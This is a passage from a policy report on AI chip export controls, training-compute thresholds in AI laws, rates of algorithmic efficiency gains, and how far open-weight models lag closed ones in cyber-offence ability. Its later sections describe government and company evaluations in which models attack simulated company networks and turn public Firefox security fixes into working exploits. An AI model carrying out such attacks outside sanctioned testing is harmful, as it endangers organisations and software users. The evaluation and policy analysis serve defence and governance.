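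He is clearly right about revision. The bureau changed the chip rules in 2023, 2024, 2025 and twice in 2026, but for different reasons than in the 1990s, when the limit rose because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. The 4,800 threshold has not changed since 2022, and most of the revisions either closed a gap that companies had found or reversed an earlier political decision. Each gap lasted long enough to matter. For example, Nvidia sold the H800 for about seven months, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it.

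Evidence on China's domestic production is mixed. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. By August 2026, according to James, domestic chips led China's market, which had previously relied on Nvidia. But market share is a poor measure of output, because Chinese companies would have gained share even with flat production once Nvidia's sales collapsed.

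The 910C, Huawei's main product for the year, has a TPP of roughly 12,800, so the planned 600,000 would equal about 485,000 H200s. The nearly 880,000 American chips that the bureau approved for sale would have added more computing power than that. If Huawei's plan is even roughly accurate, China could not yet replace what the controls were holding back. Other American rules help to prevent it from doing so by restricting its access to chipmaking machines and fast memory. Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has also made foreign chip factories check more carefully whom they are producing for.

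The claim that the controls created this competitor is harder to test. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they had previously avoided. Beijing has since turned away most of the hundreds of thousands of H200s it was offered, although they were better than domestic chips, which suggests that it would now protect the industry even without the controls. This weakens Nvidia's argument that selling to China would keep the country dependent on American technology. It also makes the effect of the controls harder to measure from 2026 on, because part of any remaining shortage is China's choice.

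## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Chip export rules limit the hardware a developer can buy, while most laws on AI development apply only to models trained with more than a stated number of operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the governor's request, describes the choice of this threshold as a compromise between what should trigger scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

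### Estimating training compute

For a language model, a good estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which makes six.

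Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The compute figure can be checked against the number of chip-hours. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta used could have produced at most 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The chips must have averaged about 35% of their top speed, which is normal for a run of this size. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 A100s.

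Only the 37 billion parameters that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token count toward its training compute. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total comes to 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, about a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The comparable Llama model used nearly four times the threshold.

### The laws and their thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first such threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. The table shows the main laws as they stood in late 2026.

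| Law | Threshold, FLOP | Revenue test | Main duties | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Notify the government, report security measures, share safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
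| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Extra duties above $500 million a year | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million a year | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The New York date comes from a legal summary that Mondaq published in April 2026. Illinois also has a law with a revenue test.

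The American order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA, because specialised models can be useful in biology at a much smaller size. The EU threshold creates only a presumption that a model is dangerous. A company can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests it is dangerous.

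California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Newsom questioned whether regulators should look at computation and cost at all instead of "the system's actual risks". In 2025 he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold.

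The laws also differ in what they count as training compute. The EU includes the compute a developer spends on generating artificial training data, which the American order did not. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer close to a threshold could therefore exceed it under one law's method but not under another's.

### The argument of 2024

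Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in a July 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents the case to policymakers. It argues that thresholds work well in fields such as medicine and aviation because quantities like a baby's birth weight are closely related to the harm, but that compute is not closely related to risk. Developers can improve a model with cleaner data, fine-tuning or tools while adding little or no training compute. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a program to recognise cats in images. A year later, researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

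Cohere also points out that small models often beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which had more than 20 times as many parameters. The two models are much closer in training operations, the measure used in the laws. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so their training took roughly 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 operations, a difference of about five times. That is still substantial, though much of the apparent advantage came from training the small model for longer.

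The primer also said that existing models probably did not meet the thresholds, and that regulators might therefore overlook immediate risks. That same month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was well above the EU threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 as well.

Heim and Koessler, who would use compute only as a first filter, worry less than Cohere that developers will game a threshold, because cutting training compute to stay under it generally produces a weaker model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article from the AI news site Transformer, argues that without compute thresholds, regulators would have to require expensive safety tests for every new model. Only the largest companies could easily afford these tests, most of which would be on models that nobody expects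 to be dangerous.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hooker's examples show that a cheaper model can catch up with an expensive one, which doesn't contradict the defenders' claim that a new dangerous ability will probably appear in the most expensive models first. A compute filter can therefore give regulators early warning of an ability but miss later, cheaper models that have it. The warning's usefulness depends on how quickly those models arrive.

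### From 3 to 60 times a year

Most later work starts from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is usually rounded to a threefold fall each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the estimate as based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text.

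In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used test scores instead. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they used 12 models from three generations of Llama to estimate how much a model improves when its developer adds compute and changes nothing else. Their main estimate was that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of six each year.

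The highest estimate comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of ability, he recorded the least compute any developer had yet used to reach it, and fitted a line through those records. The compute required fell by a median factor of 16 a year across the levels, and by a factor of almost 60 in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most.

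Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed all of these in 2026. Its review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times.

The last column of the table shows the lead time for a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP when the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, calculated with the formula from the start of the report, t = ln(C/T) / ln(r).

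| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Time to reach 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Test scores, mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from all the evidence | 10 times | 1 year |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 10 months |
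| Scher, weighted average | Same data | 60 times | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because each author counts different things. The 2024 figure leaves out everything after pre-training, while Scher includes any method that helps a later developer catch up, even training on a stronger model's answers. He also compares models at their highest reasoning effort, so the measured performance of recent models reflects computation they perform when answering, which isn't included in their training total.

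The data are also thin. Scher's trend lines for different levels of ability show the compute needed falling by anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold per year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which an Anthropic model matched about a week later with much less compute. That line is steep because Grok 3 was inefficient, not because the state of the art improved tenfold in a week. The median is safer to use than the average, because when Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B in response to a critic, the median stayed at 16 while the average dropped from 57 to 44.

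Newer models may also do better partly because their developers trained them with the tests in mind, which would make progress look faster than it is. Some of the statistical models assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has objected that this assumption could distort the result by as much as a factor of nine.

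*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests that the assumption is badly wrong. It found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. Improvements shared across the industry reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5 over the period it studied. Yet the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, through a mix of shared methods, company secrets and features of particular models. One efficient company may therefore be able to produce a capability with less compute than a threshold specifies long before most others can reproduce it.

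For a legal threshold, the right measure is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, because a dangerous model below the threshold matters however its developer got there. That is a reason to expect a fall of more than threefold a year. Even the critic who called Scher's method unreliable predicted that the least compute needed to reach one high level of ability would fall about 13-fold in a year, while Scher had predicted 20-fold. Artificial Analysis has since rescaled its index, so neither forecast can be checked against current scores.

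But future gains may not match the past average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Hans Gundlach, estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times and attributes 72% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. On those figures, the switch improved efficiency by a factor of roughly 350, a better balance between model size and training data by 3.7, and everything else in the study by 2.6.

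Josephson also found that the transformer helps most in large training runs. For runs of 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may therefore have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware. These results are extrapolated from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, and they leave out gains from later training. If they are right, the sudden jumps that the lead-time formula omits could matter more than the average rate of progress.

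Legislation is slow by comparison. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, about 18 months before the law takes effect. If the training compute needed for a capability falls sixfold or more each year, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in less than 18 months.

### What the count misses

When the EU drafted its law, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only that part, since fine-tuning typically added about 1%. Their recommendation was reasonable in 2024 but is now outdated. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI describes three problems with counting compute. The first is that an operation used for later training can add far more ability than one used for pre-training.

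DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training the base version of V3 to reason through problems, rewarding correct answers. The model's score on a contest for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 10% to 71%. This training used about a fifth as much compute as the original pre-training, so a rule that counts all operations equally would put the total at only about 3.9 × 10^24 operations, still well below the EU threshold.

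The second problem is that some computation is left out of the total. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's output (distillation), and most rules count only the smaller model's training. Some developers also use compute to build reward models, which are separate models that grade answers during training. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating artificial training data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU would count that compute, but the American order would not have.

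Epoch AI's third problem arises after training. A developer can give a model a web browser, a coding environment or other software, and it can then do things that the bare model couldn't. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" because they don't come from improving the base model. They describe three kinds:

- Inference gains come from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.
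- Systems gains come from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- Asset gains come from something only certain users have, such as secret data or special equipment. Specialised data has sometimes improved a model as much as 1,000 times more pre-training would have.

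A single user can afford a lot of inference, and none of it counts toward a training threshold. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. A user who had it generate a billion tokens on one hard problem would use 7.4 × 10^19 operations, about 1/44,000 of what DeepSeek used to train it.

One objection is that a weak model remains weak whatever software is added to it. Most impressive demonstrations of added software, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so a compute threshold would still have covered many of those models. Goemans and colleagues accept this but answer that the minimum ability available to everyone keeps rising, so more people can cause harm even if the best systems stay ahead. Their answer is convincing for bounded harms, where a system only has to be good enough, but weaker for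 abilities that only the best models have, because the size of the base model still matters most for those.

### Changing the threshold

To keep pace with improving methods, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from 10^25 operations to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years if methods improve threefold a year, or to 10^23 if they improve tenfold a year. Llama 3 8B, a small model trained with about 7 × 10^23 operations, would be well above the 10^23 threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, so university groups would have to file the same reports as Google.

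Even a fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the EU would regulate far more models than it had planned, because many companies had already spent over $10 million on a training run while very few had spent $100 million. Forecasters estimated in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26.

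Heim and Koessler favor raising the threshold if tests show that models just above it pose little risk. The EU can change its threshold without rewriting the AI Act. California's technology department has to recommend updates each year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

A relative threshold would avoid the growing caseload. It could cover, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The same forecasters expected this threshold to cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But it would also shorten the lead time, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for a given capability falls. In the next table, the largest run is assumed to start at 10^26 and grow fivefold each year, which is roughly the recent trend according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

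| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fixed threshold of 10^25 | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 8 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

A relative threshold is therefore useful for spotting new capabilities but badly suited to containing them. It would also be awkward to enforce, because companies often keep their training compute secret and a developer might not know whether its own model was covered. A model could also no longer be covered once a competitor trained a bigger one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before.

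### Testing models or regulating companies

Testing what a model can do is the most direct approach. A dangerous capability would trigger the same duties whether it took 10^24 or 10^26 operations to create. But tests come late, and somebody has to choose which models to test. As a compromise, some versions of SB 1047 also covered any model that performs as well as those above a compute threshold. Developers can check this with ordinary public tests before paying for specialised ones in areas such as biology or hacking. Transformer calls the clause "a bit of a fudge", since good general scores don't prove a model is dangerous. It would at least have brought DeepSeek-V3 under the same rules as Llama 3.1.

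Tests can also miss abilities that users find later. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of what it can do. They also suggest repeating the tests after release, as people discover better tools and prompts. Both changes would make testing more useful but more expensive. Repeated tests do little about a model that anyone can already download, because its developer can't withdraw it.

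Rules for companies cover everything a developer does. A regulator could require an AI company to have a safety team, internal reporting channels and a process for reviewing risks, including those that come from longer reasoning or new tools. The company would then have to review the risks of a new coding agent even if the model inside it hadn't changed. Goemans and colleagues see this as a useful foundation but list several drawbacks. Licences would favour established companies, paperwork could replace safety work, and nobody would be responsible for what other people do with a published model.

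They would give some duties to companies that build powerful products on other people's models, and they discuss having cloud providers watch for suspicious use. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would gain if other companies shared the burden, but a model's developer can't in fact see every product built on it. Cloud monitoring faces serious privacy problems, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown it to be workable.

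The revenue test in California's SB 53 applies on top of the compute threshold, so it can only reduce the number of developers with the full set of duties. A start-up that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have only the lighter duties while its revenue stayed below $500 million. A model with the same abilities trained with 10^25 operations would not count as a frontier model under SB 53, whatever the size of the company that developed it.

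## Frontier AI abilities in small and open-weight models

Laws that cover only models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations leave out nearly every model that a person can run at home. How much this matters depends on how soon those models gain abilities that only the largest ones had before. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters. It may still need a rack of expensive chips, unless it is also small enough to run on cheap hardware. An ability is hardest to control once a small, open-weight model has it, because the developer can't withdraw the model and almost anyone can afford to run it.

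### How quickly models shrink

*Small models, big threats*, by Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND, measures the shrinking directly. Puri downloaded test results for more than 5,000 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date he took all the models above a given score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below, so that one unusually small model could not set the trend. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. (The study appeared in January 2026, but it cites web pages consulted in May 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then.)

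The best score on that leaderboard was 52%, well above 35%, so the tenfold fall applies to abilities that were no longer new. Puri also acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to do well on these tests.

He then estimated how much computing several kinds of misuse would need if run on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He based the scale of each campaign on a real case, such as a political bot network or an email fraud against a company. For every campaign, ten Nvidia V100s would provide more computing than his highest estimate. The V100 is a data-centre chip from 2017 that American export rules don't restrict, and a buyer could get ten second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

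The obvious remedy is to lower the limit on computing power until it covers such systems. To see what else that would catch, Puri estimated the computing needed for five ordinary jobs:

| Job | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| Transcribing calls at a 20-seat call centre for 8 hours | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening email for 1,000 staff for 8 hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects from one self-driving car for 4 hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
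| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

He concluded that each of these jobs needs more computing than any of the misuse campaigns, so no lower limit could stop the misuse and spare legitimate work. His own inputs don't quite support "each". A fraud campaign in the middle of his ranges might send 10,000 emails of 300 tokens, written by a model with 7 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes

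2 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^16 operations,

which is more than the call centre or the email filter needs. But his policy conclusion survives, because a limit low enough to stop the fraud would still stop the protein research and the recommendation engine. Screening what a model writes is no easier, since the script for a fraudulent phone call can look much like ordinary telemarketing.

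The weakest part of the study is its assumption that models this small can carry out the campaigns. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved it. One experiment he cites found models with 7 billion parameters about as persuasive on political questions as many larger ones, which makes the assumption plausible for writing messages. It is much less plausible for breaking into a computer network, which takes many steps that depend on each other. Government testers have measured that ability more carefully than most, and their results can be used to compare the strongest closed models with the open-weight models that follow them.

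### The lag in cyber ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network has deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, so finishing it shows that a model can attack a small, badly protected company without human help.

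In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how many months open-weight models were behind closed ones. AISI gave both kinds of model the same tests, found the closed model that each open one matched, and counted the months between their release dates. The main test set had 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

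AISI summarised this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. In the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

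The method measures only past progress. A four-month lag in June meant that GLM-5.2 had caught up with the leading models of February, but in April Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps and did not support conclusions about anything other than cyber ability.

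The next result came within weeks, when UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. Moonshot had promised to publish the parameters by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Open-weight models were therefore less than four months behind in completing the attack once, but could not yet complete it reliably.

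Kimi K3 did worse on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. It never reached the last stage, which is taking full control of the target, while the leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In a Reuters report, Baptista and Chen describe the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's policy of restricting Mythos. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had reached the public. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic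 sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones, so its conclusion needs checking against independent tests.

The security firm Irregular got more mixed results. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test (The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Irregular also tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in open-source code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, so some of its apparent discoveries may have been recall (Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*).

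*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment that Epoch AI ran in the autumn. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. A published fix reveals where the flaw is. The model built a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It could not have memorised these attacks, because all six versions are newer than the model. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers had first spent over $100,000 on setup and testing. About the same amount of computing produced no working attack on Chrome.

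Estimates of the lag vary. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with older American models on cyber tasks and on its full set of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 on an index that combines many cyber tests.

| Evaluator | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
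| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All abilities | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI's parent agency, as reported by The Straits Times | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months in general and by longer in cyber. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than in general, so it is unclear whether open-weight developers are further behind in cyber than in other areas.

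Part of the disagreement arises because a short task tests one skill, while a simulated network also requires the model to follow a plan for hours. Measuring the lag in months is also a problem, because leading models improve in jumps. An open model that scores just below Mythos Preview is matched to the previous leaders, which came out in February. If it scores slightly higher, it is matched to Mythos Preview in April, and the lag shrinks by two months although its ability has hardly changed.

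Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for models that run on home computers. In 2025 it estimated that models able to run on one high-end gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. These models must fit in the card's memory, a limit that the open-weight comparisons leave out. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, which take up 640 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, while a gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory.

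### How abilities reach cheaper models

Compression reduces the memory a model needs. The most common form is quantization, in which a developer stores each parameter with fewer bits and accepts a small loss of accuracy. At four bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 shrinks to 160 gigabytes, which is still far too much for a gaming card, but a model with 30 billion parameters shrinks from 60 gigabytes to 15 and fits easily. Anyone can quantize an open-weight model without the original developer's help.

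Distillation lets a developer train a model on a stronger model's answers without repeating the stronger model's training. People disagree about how much Chinese developers have relied on it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

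The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse in cyber than the leading American models, possibly because a developer can only distill answers it can obtain. Blocking the public's cyber requests would then slow imitation as well as misuse, since it also keeps the answers out of other developers' training data.

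But a developer can also teach the skill without a stronger model to copy. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. An attack on a practice network either works or fails, and that result serves as feedback. Published methods, such as those behind DeepSeek-V3, help too.

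Prices fall along with size. OpenAI charged $120 for a million tokens of GPT-4's output in early 2023. Puri notes that GPT-4.1, which does about as well on many tests, came out two years later at a fifteenth of that price, a fall of almost fourfold a year. Open-weight models are cheaper still. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. Customers who only need those tasks, including criminals, have little reason to pay for the closed model.

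Smaller versions of models also gain frontier abilities quickly. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

### Convergence or a lasting lead

Gundlach and colleagues, in their work on "meek" models, expect cheap models to end up close to expensive ones. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises their comparison of two developers that use the same data and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. One spends $1,000 on training every year, while the other starts at the same amount and raises its spending 3.6-fold each year.

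A simplified version of their mathematics shows why the gap first grows and then shrinks. A model's prediction error has a minimum that no amount of training removes. Suppose the part above that minimum falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is effective compute, and that a fixed budget buys g times as much effective compute each year. After t years the difference between the two models' errors is proportional to

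g^(−at) − (3.6g)^(−at).

According to the MIT summary, better algorithms double effective compute about every eight months and better chips double it every two years, so g is 4. If a is 0.15, a typical value from studies of language models, the gap is widest after 3.4 years. After ten years it has fallen to 45% of that peak, even though the richer developer is by then spending $366 million a year and the other is spending $1,000.

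The result depends on both developers' models learning to imitate the same human text. The MIT researchers are unsure whether it holds once models train on data generated by other models, or learn skills that people don't have. The practice environments used for GLM-5.3 are a step toward such training. The researchers also accept that a small difference in ability can have large effects in a contest between adversaries, and computer security is such a contest.

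Under the performance effect, the leaders use the same improvements to move ahead, and the cyber results so far fit that. By the time GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview, the leaders had moved further ahead. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run. This network is much better protected and has no planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the network, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

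Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Sol could not crack the same network.

The leaders' edge does not remove the danger, because much misuse only needs a model that is good enough. A bank with skilled staff and the newest model may stay ahead of attackers who have GLM-5.3, but a small company that installs updates months late is exposed to them however capable GPT-6 Astra is. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task holds back most cybercrime. He thinks the bigger change is that criminals can run a capable agent privately and use it at every stage of an attack, so a good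 open-weight model matters more than an excellent restricted one.

### What a few months can buy

Companies that restrict their strongest models are trying to give defenders a head start before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI limits who can use the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies make organisations register before using the models best able to exploit security flaws. If open-weight models follow in four to seven months, defenders have that long to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool that nobody can switch off.

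Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai wants defensive tools to be available to small security teams and open-source developers, who it says most need help, and not only to customers of a few closed-model companies. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but held back the parameters for only two weeks. That may be long enough to test a model, but few organisations could repair much in that time.

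There is good evidence that defenders used the months after April to find and fix vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 in important software, though far fewer may have been fixed. FoxxeLabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix*, a secondary source, credits Mythos Preview with helping Mozilla repair 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median of 19 days between publishing a fix and releasing it, among the fixes it studied. Mozilla has since shortened that wait by moving from monthly to roughly weekly small updates, and Chrome now updates weekly too.

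Firefox had received several months of help from Mythos Preview and was already updating about once a week when Epoch AI ran its tests, but GLM-5.3 still broke into all six versions. With weekly updates, a fix published at a random moment waits an average of three and a half days for the next release, while the fastest attack took 12 hours. Finding more flaws can temporarily make this worse, because attackers can use each published fix to locate a flaw before users receive the update. Ament and colleagues therefore suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. GLM-5.3's attacks on the latest versions relied on a second, previously unknown flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla repaired.

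Most organisations repair software more slowly than Mozilla. According to Anthropic's post, business software typically takes many weeks or months to repair, so a lag of four months may allow time for a single round of updates. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

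It is harder to tell whether the restriction prevented much harm. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's parameters had been public in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive overhaul of software he now expected.

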